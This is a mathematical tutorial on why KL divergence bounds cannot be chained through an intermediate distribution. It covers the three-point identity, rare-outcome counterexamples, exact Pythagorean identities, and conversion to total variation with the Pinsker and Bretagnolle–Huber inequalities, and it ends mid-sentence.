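# Chaining bounds on KL divergence without a triangle inequality

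## Why KL divergence cannot be chained directly

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P||Q), measures how much a probability distribution P differs from another distribution Q. It is the expected value under P of log(P/Q). Like a distance, it is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are equal. But KL(P||Q) generally differs from KL(Q||P), and KL does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that going through an intermediate point is never shorter than going directly.

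The lack of a triangle inequality matters whenever a proof tries to bound KL(P||R) through an intermediate distribution Q. Suppose KL(P||Q) ≤ ε and KL(Q||R) ≤ ε. A triangle inequality would give KL(P||R) ≤ 2ε, but this bound is false in general. Replacing 2ε with a larger function of ε does not help, because KL(P||R) can be arbitrarily large for any ε > 0, however small.

### Definitions, on two coins

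Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads with probability 0.25. With natural logarithms, KL(P||Q) = 0.5 log 2 + 0.5 log(2/3) = 0.144 nats, while KL(Q||P) = 0.131 nats. If Q never landed heads, KL(P||Q) would be infinite, because heads would have positive probability under P and zero probability under Q.

Several other measures will stand in for KL at one point or another:

| Measure | Definition | Value for the two coins |
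| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation (TV) | half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q | 0.25 |
| Hellinger distance (H) | square root of the sum of (√P − √Q)² | 0.261, so H² = 0.068 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) | average KL divergence of P and of Q from their midpoint (P+Q)/2 | 0.034 |
| Rényi divergence (D_α) | log of the sum of P^α Q^(1−α), divided by α − 1 | D_2 = 0.288 |
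| Chi-squared divergence (χ²) | expected value under Q of (P/Q − 1)² | 0.333 |

TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. TV, H and the square root of JS are metrics, so they are symmetric, are zero only when the distributions are equal, and satisfy the triangle inequality.

The Rényi divergences D_α are a family in which a larger α gives more weight to outcomes where the density ratio P(x)/Q(x) is large. D_α tends to KL as α tends to 1, and to the logarithm of the largest density ratio, here log 2 = 0.693, as α tends to infinity. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that D_α never decreases as α grows. They also give the identity D_2 = log(1 + χ²) and the ordering H² ≤ KL ≤ D_2 ≤ χ². For the coins, these four values are 0.068, 0.144, 0.288 and 0.333. Van Erven and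 Harremoës omit the factor of 1/2 from total variation, and other authors include one in H², so a constant copied from one paper into another can easily be off by a factor of two.

Proofs often rely on two properties of KL. One is the data processing inequality, which states that applying the same function, possibly a random one, to both distributions cannot increase their divergence. QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures* explains that garbling data never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. For example, if an observer misreports each toss with probability 0.1, the fair coin still looks fair, the other coin appears to land heads with probability 0.3, and the divergence falls from 0.144 to 0.087.

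By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two distributions over sequences is the sum of the expected KL divergences at each step, with the expectation taken under P. Two independent tosses give 2 × 0.144 = 0.288. If the second toss takes place only after heads, the total is 0.144 + 0.5 × 0.144 = 0.216, because heads comes up half the time under P. The chain rule is exact, but it adds divergences across the steps of a sequence, so it can't be used to bound the divergence from P to R through a third distribution.

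### The three-point identity

What goes wrong in that passage can be written down exactly. Start from the definition and insert Q into the ratio:

KL(P||R) = Σ P log(P/R) = Σ P log(P/Q) + Σ P log(Q/R).

The first sum on the right is KL(P||Q). The second would be KL(Q||R) if the average ran over Q, but it runs over P. Writing P as Q + (P − Q) separates the part that is KL(Q||R) from the part that is not:

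KL(P||R) = KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||R) + Σ (P − Q) log(Q/R).

This is the three-point identity. KL divergence cannot be chained directly because bounding each link bounds the first two terms but not the last sum, called the cross term.

In *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading*, Aboussalah (2026) uses the identity to study asset prices and traces it to work by Chen and Teboulle in 1993. The paper's version assumes that all three divergences are finite and that the same outcomes are impossible under all three distributions. It also uses the opposite sign. Aboussalah defines the "Pythagorean defect" as the sum of the links minus the end-to-end divergence, so when the defect is positive, the sum of the links is an upper bound on the end-to-end divergence.

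The name comes from plane geometry, where the law of cosines has the same form. If KL is like half a squared length, the cross term is the inner product of the step from P to Q with the step from Q to R. It is zero when the steps are perpendicular and positive when they point in roughly the same direction. When R = P, the second step reverses the first, and the cross term equals −(KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||P)), which cancels the other two terms.

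For many standard families, the cross term is literally an inner product. An exponential family is a set of distributions proportional to a(x)e^(λ·φ(x)), where the base distribution a and the statistics φ are fixed and the parameter λ varies. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that if Q and R belong to one such family, the cross term is the inner product of two differences, the average of φ under P minus its average under Q, and the parameter of Q minus that of R. P can be any distribution under which φ has a finite average. For coins with heads probabilities p, q and r, the parameter is the log-odds of heads, and the cross term is (p − q)[log(q/(1−q)) − log(r/(1−r))].

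Bullock's *An example where the Kullback-Leibler divergence breaks the triangle inequality* gives a simple test case with three coins, whose heads probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. Converted from bits to nats, the links are 0.144 and 0.092. The log-odds of 0.25 and 0.1 differ by log 3, so the cross term is (0.5 − 0.25) × 1.099 = 0.275. The divergence from the first coin to the third is therefore 0.511, more than twice the sum of the links.

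The absolute differences between P and Q sum to 2·TV(P,Q), so the cross term is at most 2·TV(P,Q) times the largest absolute value of log(Q/R). Small links make TV(P,Q) small, but they do not limit the largest value of log(Q/R), because KL(Q||R) is only the average of log(Q/R) under Q. An outcome that Q almost never produces can have a very large ratio Q/R and barely affect that average.

The cross term can cause two problems in a proof, and they have different remedies. It can be comparable in size to the links, which makes errors grow faster than linearly, or it can be arbitrarily larger than the links.

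### The mild failure: quadratic growth

The KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared difference between their means, so moving the mean by √(2ε) gives a divergence of exactly ε. This is a special case of the general formula for Gaussians, which *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes as its starting point.

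Shifting the mean of a unit-variance Gaussian n times in the same direction, with a KL divergence of ε per step, moves it a total distance of n√(2ε). The end-to-end divergence is half the square of that distance, or n²ε, whereas adding the divergences of the steps gives only nε. For example, ten steps of 0.01 nats each produce an end-to-end divergence of 1 nat, although they sum to 0.1. To keep the end-to-end divergence within 0.1 nats over ten equal steps, each step could be at most 0.001 nats.

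The divergence between the endpoints depends on the directions of the steps. In several dimensions, n equal steps at right angles to one another give a divergence of exactly nε, and steps that cancel give less. But a proof that uses only the size of each step has to allow for the worst case, in which they all point in the same direction.

This failure is mild for Gaussians because the square root of KL still satisfies the triangle inequality, at least approximately when the divergences are small. For Gaussians of equal variance, √(2KL) is the distance between the means in standard deviations, so the inequality holds exactly. Small changes within other smooth families behave similarly, since KL is then approximately a quadratic form given by the Fisher metric. Even when the Gaussians' variances differ, Xiao and colleagues prove that if two links in a chain have small divergences ε₁ and ε₂,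 the divergence from one end to the other is at most about (√ε₁ + √ε₂)². The bound grows with the number of links, but it still goes to zero as the divergences of the links do.

### The severe failure: rare outcomes

Without such structure, even that much can fail. Let the three coins land heads with probabilities p = 0.01, q = 0.001 and r = e^(−100), which is about the chance of 144 heads in a row from a fair coin. Probabilities this small are common for long sequences.

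The first link is small because both coins nearly always land tails: KL(P||Q) = 0.014. In the second link, the logarithm of q/r for heads is about 93 nats, but Q produces heads only once in a thousand tosses, so KL(Q||R) = 0.092. P produces heads ten times as often as Q, so the same 93 nats get ten times the weight in KL(P||R). That divergence is 0.944, about nine times the sum of the two links.

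A family of coins turns this into an unlimited gap. Fix a small δ, let L be large, and set

p = δ/log L, q = δ/L, r = e^(−L).

KL(P‖Q) is less than δ, because heads contribute p log(p/q) < δ and tails contribute a negative amount. KL(Q‖R) is q × L = δ, minus a small correction. But the main term of KL(P‖R) is p × L = δL/log L, which grows without bound as L grows. Meanwhile p tends to zero, so the total variation distance between P and R does too.

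The table below gives the figures for all three sets of coins, with δ = 0.01 and L = 10⁶ in the last column. The "quadratic estimate" row is (√first link + √second link)², the largest value the mild failure alone would allow.

| | 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 | 0.01, 0.001, e^(−100) | δ = 0.01, L = 10⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First link, P to Q | 0.144 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Second link, Q to R | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.010 |
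| Cross term | 0.275 | 0.838 | 723.8 |
| End-to-end divergence | 0.511 | 0.944 | 723.8 |
| Quadratic estimate | 0.467 | 0.178 | 0.035 |
| TV between P and R | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.0007 |

In the last column, each of the two links is at most 0.01 nats, but the end-to-end divergence is about 724 nats. The probability of any event still differs by less than 0.001 between P and R.

The end-to-end divergence can even be infinite while each link stays at most δ. Suppose that under all three distributions we draw k = 1, 2, 3, … with probability 2^(−k), then toss a coin from the family above, with L chosen so large that the coin's end-to-end divergence exceeds 2^k. By the chain rule, the divergence of each link is an average of numbers no larger than δ, so it is also at most δ. The end-to-end divergence is an average too, but its kth term is 2^(−k) times a number greater than 2^k. Every term therefore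 exceeds 1, and the sum is infinite.

The problem also occurs in models that were not built around e^(−100). Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, describe a room whose temperature, on a scale from 1 to 100, depends on the settings of two air conditioners. They simplify the model twice, each time deleting the influence of one air conditioner, and compare the predictions when both are set to 100. The KL divergence is 0.22 nats for the first simplification and 0.39 for the second. Between the original and the twice-simplified model it is 1.52 nats, which is more than the sum of the two steps, 0.61.

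Temperatures of 5 and above account for much of the excess. Under Rischel and Weichwald's definitions, these temperatures have a probability of about 0.13 in the original model, 0.02 after one simplification and 0.0002 after two. The second step cuts the probability by a factor of a hundred. This adds little to the KL divergence when the average is taken over the once-simplified model, which rarely predicts such temperatures, but much more when it is taken over the original. Rischel and Weichwald also prove that for any ε and K, there are two simplifications that each have a divergence of at most ε but together have a divergence of more than K.

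### Symmetrising does not help

The Jeffreys divergence, J(P,Q) = KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||P), is symmetric but still violates the triangle inequality. John D. Cook's *Turning K-L divergence into a metric* gives an example using coins with heads probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The Jeffreys divergences from the first coin to the second and from the second to the third sum to 0.135, but the divergence from the first to the third is 0.270.

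That factor of two is exact. For two coins, J is the difference in heads probability times the difference in log-odds. Each link multiplies its own change in log-odds by 0.1, so the two links sum to 0.1 times the total change. The direct comparison multiplies the total change by 0.2, which is twice as much and matches the quadratic growth seen earlier.

The Jeffreys divergence J also fails to chain when some outcomes are rare. For the coins with L = 10⁶, J is 0.008 and 0.010 on the two links but about 724 end to end. The reverse divergences that J adds are tiny for these coins, so requiring them to be small does not exclude this example.

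Taking the square root of KL is not enough to restore the triangle inequality. *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) notes that √KL is generally not a metric. For Bullock's coins, the square roots of the link divergences add up to 0.683, which is less than the square root of the end-to-end divergence, 0.715. Changing the Rényi order does not restore the inequality either. For coins with heads probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1, van Erven and Harremoës compute D_1/2 = log 2 for each link and infinity end to end.

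### What to settle before choosing a tool

A bound on KL(R||Q) cannot replace one on KL(Q||R). If Q lands heads with probability 0.01 and R never does, KL(R||Q) is 0.010 and KL(Q||R) is infinite. When the known bounds are on KL(Q||P) and KL(Q||R), where Q is the middle distribution, a lemma in *Rounding via Low Dimensional Embeddings* (2022) gives H²(P,R) ≤ KL(Q||P) + KL(Q||R), with H² running from 0 to 2, as above. The lemma does not bound KL(P||R). If P, Q and R land heads with probabilities 0.01, 0.001 and e^(−100), the right-hand side is about 0.099, but KL(P||R) is 0.944.

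A bound on TV(P,R) is enough if the proof only needs to control the probability of an event or the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the 724 nats in the table don't matter there. But a small TV doesn't bound KL(P||R) itself, or the average of an unbounded quantity such as log(P/R), so it isn't enough if the next step of the proof needs one of these.

Quadratic growth loosens the bound more as the number of links increases. With two links of equal size, the bound is twice what simple addition would give, which is acceptable in most proofs. With a thousand, it is a thousand times what addition would give, and it may be better to look for an argument that compares P with R directly.

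Finally, if the density ratios are bounded, so that |log(Q/R)| is at most B for every outcome, the cross term is at most 2B·TV(P,Q). For any fixed B, the end-to-end divergence then goes to zero as the link divergences do. For the coins with L = 10⁶, B is about a million.

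## Exact identities to try first

In a chain of two links, KL(P||R) equals KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||R) plus a cross term, Σ (P − Q) log(Q/R). If the cross term is zero, KL(P||R) is exactly the sum of the two links and the proof needs no triangle inequality, so this is worth checking before trying to bound the term. The proof writer can often choose Q, and some choices make the cross term zero.

### Moment matching

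When Q and R belong to the same exponential family, the cross term is the inner product of their difference in parameters with the difference between the averages of the statistics φ under P and under Q. If those averages agree, the cross term is zero and, whether or not P belongs to the family,

KL(P||R) = KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||R).

Since KL(Q||R) is never negative, it also follows, as Dymetman points out, that Q is the member of the family closest to P.

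For Gaussians the statistics are x and x², so Q must have the same mean and variance as P, while R can be any Gaussian. If P is uniform between −√3 and √3, it has mean 0 and variance 1, so Q is the standard normal distribution and KL(P||Q) = 0.1765. If R has mean 1 and variance 4, KL(Q||R) = log 2 + (1 + 1)/8 − 1/2 = 0.4431. Computing KL(P||R) directly gives 0.6196, the sum of the two.

If Q and R have the same variance σ², the x² terms cancel in log(Q/R), so only the means of P and Q have to agree. If the mean of P exceeds that of Q by η, the cross term is η times the difference between the means of Q and R, divided by σ².

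A matching Q does not always exist. *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (Bec, Le Corre and Garivier, 2026) gives the example of densities on the positive numbers proportional to e^(θx) · e^(−x)/(1+x³). These have a finite integral only for θ ≤ 1, and their mean is largest at θ = 1, where it equals 1, so no Q in the family matches a P with mean 2.

Bec and colleagues' main result is a reason to do this step before converting to another measure. They consider the smooth f-divergences, which average a smooth convex function of the density ratio. Each has its own analogue of an exponential family, but KL is the only one for which matching moments always finds the family's best approximation to P. For Hellinger distance and reverse KL, matching moments can fail to find it even with only three outcomes.

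### Projection onto a convex set

Sometimes Q is instead the closest point to R in some set C of distributions. Suppose C is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and let P* be the member with the smallest KL(P*||R). Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, calls P* the I-projection of R and proves that every P in C satisfies

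KL(P||R) ≥ KL(P||P*) + KL(P*||R).

This holds because the mixture (1 − a)P* + aP is still in C for small a > 0, so its divergence from R cannot be smaller than that of P*. The derivative of this divergence at a = 0 is therefore at least zero. That derivative is Σ (P − P*) log(P*/R), which is the cross term with P* in the middle.

This is a generalised Pythagorean theorem, with KL in place of squared distance. In ordinary space, a point outside a convex body, its projection onto the body, and any other point of the body form a triangle with a right or obtuse angle at the projection. The square of the side opposite that angle is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the other two.

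Equality, which corresponds to a right angle, holds if the segment from every P in C to P* can continue a little way beyond P* without leaving C, because the derivative must then be at least zero in both directions and is therefore zero. Csiszár also proves equality when C consists of all distributions that give prescribed averages to finitely many functions, or of all joint distributions with two prescribed marginals. With prescribed averages, P* is usually R reweighted by an exponential of those functions, so this is moment matching again, starting from R instead of P. Equality can fail with infinitely many prescribed averages, as Csiszár shows with an example on the unit interval.

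If equality holds on C, then KL(P||R) and KL(P||P*) differ by the same constant for every P in C. Projecting R directly onto a smaller convex set inside C therefore gives the same result as first projecting R onto C to get P*, then projecting P* onto the smaller set.

A similar result holds for choosing the best model of a fixed P. Let Q minimise KL(P||Q) over a set that contains the normalised geometric mixtures Q^(1−t)R^t of its members. *Geometric Aspects of Data-Processing of Markov Chains* (2022) gives the inequality KL(P||R) ≥ KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||R) for every R in the set, with equality when the set is an exponential family.

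### A lower bound cited as an upper bound

Csiszár's inequality runs in the opposite direction from a triangle inequality. This is easy to forget because the result is called a "Pythagorean theorem", and the usual mistake is to cite it for KL(P||R) ≤ KL(P||P*) + KL(P*||R).

Bullock's three coins show the error. Let C be all coins with a heads probability of at least 0.25, and let R be the coin with probability 0.1. The closest member of C to R is the coin Q with probability 0.25, and the fair coin P is also in C. All the conditions of the theorem hold, but KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||R) is 0.236, while KL(P||R) is 0.511. The coins with L = 10⁶, whose end-to-end divergence is about 724 nats, also meet the conditions if C is all coins with a heads probability of at least q.

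For coins, the cross term is positive exactly when q lies strictly between p and r. So a quick way to test a claimed upper bound is to choose three coins with increasing or decreasing probabilities of heads, check that they meet the proof's stated conditions, and compute both sides.

The inequality can still be used in upper bounds. Dropping the term KL(P*||R) gives KL(P||P*) ≤ KL(P||R), so if P is known to lie in C, replacing R with its projection onto C cannot increase the divergence from P. *Potential-Function Proofs for First-Order Methods* (2017) presents this property as a tool for analysing optimisation algorithms that project onto a convex set. But using the sum of the links as an upper bound requires proving equality, which a constraint such as "expected cost at most c" doesn't guarantee. If R violates the constraint, P* has an expected cost of exactly c, and equality generally fails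 for any P whose expected cost is lower.

### KL among the Bregman divergences

The Pythagorean geometry belongs to a wider class. Given a differentiable convex function F, the Bregman divergence D(p||q) = F(p) − F(q) − ∇F(q)·(p − q) is the gap at p between F and its tangent at q. Taking F(x) = ½‖x‖² gives half the squared Euclidean distance, and taking F(x) = Σ x log x on probability vectors gives KL. Every Bregman divergence has the three-point property

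D(p||r) = D(p||q) + D(q||r) + (p − q)·(∇F(q) − ∇F(r)).

The proof substitutes the definition three times, and the values of F cancel. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) writes it out line by line. For KL, the difference in gradients is log(q/r), which recovers the cross term.

*Bregman Voronoi Diagrams* (2007) calls the two steps orthogonal when the last term is zero. The projection theorem also applies here. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) proves the equality case for affine sets, which are flat sets with no edges inside the space, and uses it to compare projecting a model in one step with doing so in two.

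Bec and colleagues recall the known result that KL is the only divergence between probability distributions that is both a Bregman divergence and an f-divergence, so it has both Bregman geometry and the data processing inequality. Rényi divergences of any order α other than 1 do not satisfy the ordinary Pythagorean inequality, but van Erven and Harremoës recover a version of it by replacing mixtures with a different kind of average that depends on α.

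### An order condition that fixes the sign

Matching the mean alone is not enough if Q and R belong to different families, but the shapes of the distributions may still determine the sign of the cross term. Yu (2010), in *Relative log-concavity and a pair of triangle inequalities*, studies distributions on the non-negative integers. P is log-concave relative to Q if both are supported on intervals, Q covers the support of P, and log(P/Q) is a concave function there. If P is log-concave relative to Q, and Q relative to R, then:

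- KL(P||R) ≥ KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||R) when P and Q have the same finite mean;
- KL(R||P) ≥ KL(R||Q) + KL(Q||P) when Q and R have the same finite mean.

For the first inequality, P exceeds Q only on an interval in the middle because log(P/Q) is concave. P is then more concentrated than Q around the same mean, so the average of any concave function is at least as large under P as under Q. Since log(Q/R) is concave, the cross term cannot be negative.

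Let P be the distribution of the number of heads from two independent coins with heads probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, Q the same count for two fair coins, and R a Poisson distribution with mean 1. All three have mean 1. D(P‖Q) is 0.222 nats and D(Q‖R) is 0.134, which sum to 0.355 when computed from unrounded values, but D(P‖R) is 0.466. If R were instead another binomial distribution with two tosses, Q and R would belong to the same exponential family, and D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖R) would sum exactly to D(P‖R).

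Yu calls these "reverse" triangle inequalities. Like Csiszár's, they are lower bounds on the end-to-end divergence, and they are useful for ranking approximations. For instance, Yu shows that among binomials with at least n trials, the best approximation to a sum of n independent coin tosses has exactly n trials and the same mean as the sum. By the same argument, a binomial with a fixed mean gets steadily closer to its Poisson limit in KL as the number of trials grows. There are parallel results for continuous distributions.

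### Mixtures

With several starting distributions P_i, the cross terms can cancel on average even if none of them is zero. Let M = Σ w_i P_i, with positive weights that sum to 1. Then for any R,

Σ w_i KL(P_i||R) = Σ w_i KL(P_i||M) + KL(M||R).

This is the compensation identity. It follows from splitting log(P_i/R) into log(P_i/M) + log(M/R), averaging under P_i, and then averaging over i with weights w_i. Because log(M/R) does not depend on i, averaging it in these two steps is the same as averaging it under M, which gives KL(M||R). The only structural condition is that M is the exact mixture with the same weights. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) uses the identity on arbitrary measurable spaces, and *On some gateways between sum rules* (2023) proves for two components that both sides are either finite or infinite together.

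The equal-weight mixture M of two coins with heads probabilities 0.5 and 0.25 has heads probability 0.375. If R has heads probability 0.1, the average KL divergence from the two coins to R is 0.302. This is the sum of the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the two coins, 0.034, and KL(M||R), 0.268.

Unlike the projection theorem, this identity gives an upper bound for a single component. None of the terms is negative, so w_i KL(P_i||R) is at most the right-hand side. In the example, the fair coin's divergence from R is at most 0.302/0.5, which is 0.603 when computed from unrounded values, and its actual value is 0.511. The rare-outcome failure cannot occur here because M gives every outcome at least w_i times its probability under P_i. The ratio P_i/M is therefore at most 1/w_i, and KL(P_i||M) is at most log(1/w_i). If the components share no outcomes, each KL(P_i||M) equals log(1/w_i), and the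 first sum is the entropy of the weights.

For two equally weighted components P₁ and P₂, setting R = P₂ gives another exact relation, KL(P₁||P₂) = 2KL(M||P₂) + 2JS(P₁,P₂). *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) uses it to sharpen a standard inequality between KL and total variation.

Csiszár used the equal-weight identity, an analogue of the parallelogram law, to show that projections exist. He considered a sequence in C whose divergences from R approach the smallest possible value. The midpoint of any two members is also in C, so its divergence cannot be below that value. By the identity, late members of the sequence must then be close to their midpoints, and hence to each other. The sequence therefore converges in total variation, and its limit is the projection if C is closed.

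### Measuring every link from the same distribution

The remaining option is to bound a different quantity for the second link. KL(P||R) always equals KL(P||Q) + Σ P log(Q/R), where the last sum is how much worse R predicts data drawn from P than Q does, in average log-probability. If the proof can bound this sum instead of KL(Q||R), the two bounds add up to a bound on KL(P||R). For Bullock's coins, the sum is 0.367, much larger than the 0.092 of KL(Q||R), and adding it to 0.144 gives the correct 0.511.

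*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) builds a calculus this way. Its theory concerns when the hidden variables in one agent's model of the world must be functions of those in another's. It uses Bayes nets, diagrams that show which earlier variables each variable depends on. A diagram's error is the KL divergence from the true distribution P to the product of P's conditional probabilities that the diagram prescribes, so every error is an average under the same P.

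Suppose one diagram makes X₂ independent of X₁ and places no restriction on X₃, while another lets X₂ depend on X₁ but makes X₃ depend only on X₂. Their errors are the mutual information I(X₁;X₂) and the conditional mutual information I(X₁;X₃|X₂), respectively. A third diagram that imposes both restrictions has error I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₃|X₂). In general, Wentworth and Lorell prove that if several diagrams are compatible with one ordering of the variables, a new diagram may take each variable's dependencies from any of them, and its error is at most the sum of theirs. This holds because the chain rule splits each diagram's error into one non-negative term per variable, and the new diagram's error is the sum of one of those terms for each variable.

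Another rule removes an intermediate distribution. If Q satisfies a diagram exactly and KL(P||Q) ≤ ε, then P satisfies the same diagram with an error of at most ε, because replacing Q's conditional probabilities with P's cannot increase the divergence from P.

These rules do not cover a proof that refactors P and then refactors the result, because the second error is an average under the refactored distribution rather than under P. A comment on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, a post about natural latents, proves for one such pair of steps that the end-to-end divergence is still at most the sum of the two errors measured from P.

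## Chaining in total variation with Pinsker's inequality

When no exact identity removes the cross term, the usual next step is to bound a quantity that does obey the triangle inequality. The most common choice is total variation, because Pinsker's inequality turns any bound on KL into a bound on TV:

TV(P,Q) ≤ √(KL(P||Q)/2).

For the fair coin and the coin with heads probability 0.25, the right-hand side is √(0.144/2) = 0.268, and the actual TV is 0.25. Pinsker's own version had a weaker constant. *Entropy methods in combinatorics* (2026) notes that Csiszár, Kemperman and Kullback independently found the constant used today.

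### Proof by reduction to two outcomes

The proof in Canonne's *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (2022) first reduces the problem to coins. For any event A, let a = P(A) and b = Q(A). Whether A happened is a function of the outcome, so by the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between coins with heads probabilities a and b is at most KL(P||Q).

We now show that the divergence between the coins is at least 2(a − b)². The divergence is zero when b = a, and its derivative with respect to b is (b − a)/(b(1 − b)), so it equals the integral of (x − a)/(x(1 − x)) from x = a to x = b. Since x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, this integral is at least the integral of 4(x − a) over the same range, which equals 2(b − a)². So |P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(KL(P||Q)/2) for every event A. TV is the largest of these differences, so it satisfies the same bound.

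The same argument covers the average of a quantity g with values between 0 and 1. If we draw x and then toss a coin that lands heads with probability g(x), the overall probability of heads is the average of g, so a bound on the probabilities of events is also a bound on averages. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) uses this device to extend the data processing inequality to averages. If g has a range of length B, the bound is B times as large. For a score between −5 and 5 and a KL divergence of 0.01, the average score can change by at most 0.71.

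### Converting a whole chain

We can chain n links by using Pinsker's inequality to convert each KL bound into a total variation (TV) bound, then adding the results. If each link has a KL divergence of at most ε, the TV between the two ends is at most n√(ε/2). Because TV is symmetric, the KL bounds can be in either direction. For example, a proof can combine a bound on KL(P||Q) for the first link with a bound on KL(R||Q) for the second to bound the TV between P and R.

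The table below gives this bound for ε = 0.01. The last column is the actual TV when all links shift the mean of a unit-variance Gaussian in the same direction.

| Number of links | Bound, n√(ε/2) | Actual TV for the Gaussians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.520 |
| 20 | 1.414 | 0.843 |

The bound is vacuous from 15 links onwards, since TV never exceeds 1. Chaining does not weaken the bound for these Gaussians. Their end-to-end KL divergence grows quadratically, as n²ε, and applying Pinsker's inequality directly to it gives the same linear bound on TV, n√(ε/2).

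For rare outcomes, applying Pinsker's inequality to each link can even give a tighter bound than applying it to the end-to-end divergence. For the coins with L = 10⁶, the two links give a bound of 0.13 on the TV between P and R, whereas the end-to-end divergence of 724 nats gives a bound of 19.

### What the conversion loses

One loss comes from the square root in Pinsker's inequality, which turns a small KL divergence into a much larger bound on TV. To guarantee a TV of at most 0.01 over ten equal links, we need a TV of at most 0.001 for each link, and Pinsker's inequality guarantees that only if the link's KL divergence is at most 0.000002.

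Converting to TV also loses information about how improbable an outcome was to begin with. Raising the probability of an event from 0.5 to 0.501 gives a TV of 0.001, and so does raising it from one in a billion to 0.001. If P is the distribution after the change and Q the one before, KL(P||Q) is 0.000002 in the first case and 0.013 in the second. A bound of KL(P||Q) ≤ 0.005 therefore rules out the second change, but converting the bound with Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ 0.05, which allows that change.

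### When Pinsker's inequality is nearly tight

The proof uses x(1 − x) ≤ 1/4, which is close to an equality only when x is near 1/2. Pinsker's inequality is therefore tightest when small differences are spread evenly over the outcomes. Suppose P gives a thousand outcomes equal probability, while Q makes half of them 2% more likely and the other half 2% less likely. The TV is 0.01 and the KL divergence is 0.00020004, so Pinsker's upper bound on the TV is 0.010001.

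Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, computes the best possible bound on TV that uses only KL, and finds that Pinsker's bound approaches it as KL goes to zero. The two are also close at moderate divergences. An expansion quoted by Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich (2012) in *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of $L_1$ balls* gives a minimum KL divergence of about 0.127 for two distributions with a TV of 0.25, and Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.125. A much better bound on a small link therefore requires information about the distributions beyond their KL divergence.

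Pinsker's inequality is loose when the change affects only rare outcomes. For coins with heads probabilities 0.01 and 0.001, the TV is 0.009 and the bound is 0.084. In the second link of the coins with L = 10⁶, the probability of heads drops from 10⁻⁸ to practically zero, so the TV is 10⁻⁸, but the bound is 0.071.

If the proof knows that the outcome is rare, it can recover some of this. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a refined inequality for two coins,

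KL ≥ (p − q)²/(2 max{p, q}) + (p − q)²/(2 max{1 − p, 1 − q}).

For the coins with probabilities 0.01 and 0.001, this reduces the bound on TV from 0.084 to 0.017, about twice the true value. A related refinement bounds the change in a single event's probability, using the event's probability under Q.

For general distributions, Berend and colleagues show that how much knowing Q can improve Pinsker's inequality depends on whether Q is "balanced", meaning that some event has probability 1/2 under Q. If Q is balanced, some P at a small TV distance t from Q has a KL divergence of almost exactly 2t², the smallest that Pinsker's inequality allows. Every distribution with a density on the real line is balanced, so knowing Q alone doesn't improve the bound much for these distributions. But if Q gives one outcome a probability of 0.99, the smallest possible KL divergence is about 25 times larger when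 t is small.

### Large divergences: the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality

Pinsker's inequality says nothing once KL reaches 2. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality,

TV(P,Q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(P||Q))),

stays below 1 for every finite KL divergence. At 5 nats it gives 0.997, where Pinsker's inequality gives 1.58.

One of the proofs in Canonne's note starts with the sums of min(P,Q) and max(P,Q) over all outcomes, which are 1 − TV and 1 + TV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these sums, 1 − TV², is at least (Σ√(PQ))². Σ√(PQ) is the average of √(Q/P) under P, which is at least e^(−KL/2) by Jensen's inequality. So 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL), which gives TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

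This inequality is mainly used to prove lower bounds, where the two distributions have to be far apart. Suppose a test must tell a fair coin from one with heads probability 0.51 after n tosses, and may err with probability at most δ on either coin. The two distributions of the n tosses must then have a TV of at least 1 − 2δ. Each toss contributes about 0.0002 nats of KL divergence. With δ equal to one in a million, Pinsker's inequality shows that the test needs at least about 10,000 tosses, and reducing δ further barely raises that figure. Bretagnolle–Huber gives about 62,000, a bound that grows in proportion to log(1/δ). Canonne uses this method to obtain a lower bound of order log(1/δ)/b² for a coin with bias b.

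If the Pinsker bound for a chain of two or more equal links exceeds 1, switching to Bretagnolle–Huber cannot bring it below 1. For the sum to be less than 1, each link's bound must be below one half, which for Bretagnolle–Huber requires a KL divergence below log(4/3) = 0.288 nats per link. Pinsker is tighter in that range, since Bretagnolle–Huber becomes the tighter of the two only above about 1.6 nats, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes. For the ten links of 0.01 nats in the table, Bretagnolle–Huber gives 0.998, while Pinsker gives 0.707.

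If the links are unequal, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality can help, but only on one link. For a link of 2.5 nats it gives a bound of 0.958, which leaves 0.042 for all the other links before the sum reaches the trivial bound of 1. A proof can use whichever inequality gives the smaller bound on each link.

### Add first, convert once

Many chains in proofs come from comparing two processes that run for T steps. If the KL divergence between their next steps is at most ε after every history, the chain rule bounds the divergence between the whole sequences by Tε. A single use of Pinsker's inequality then gives

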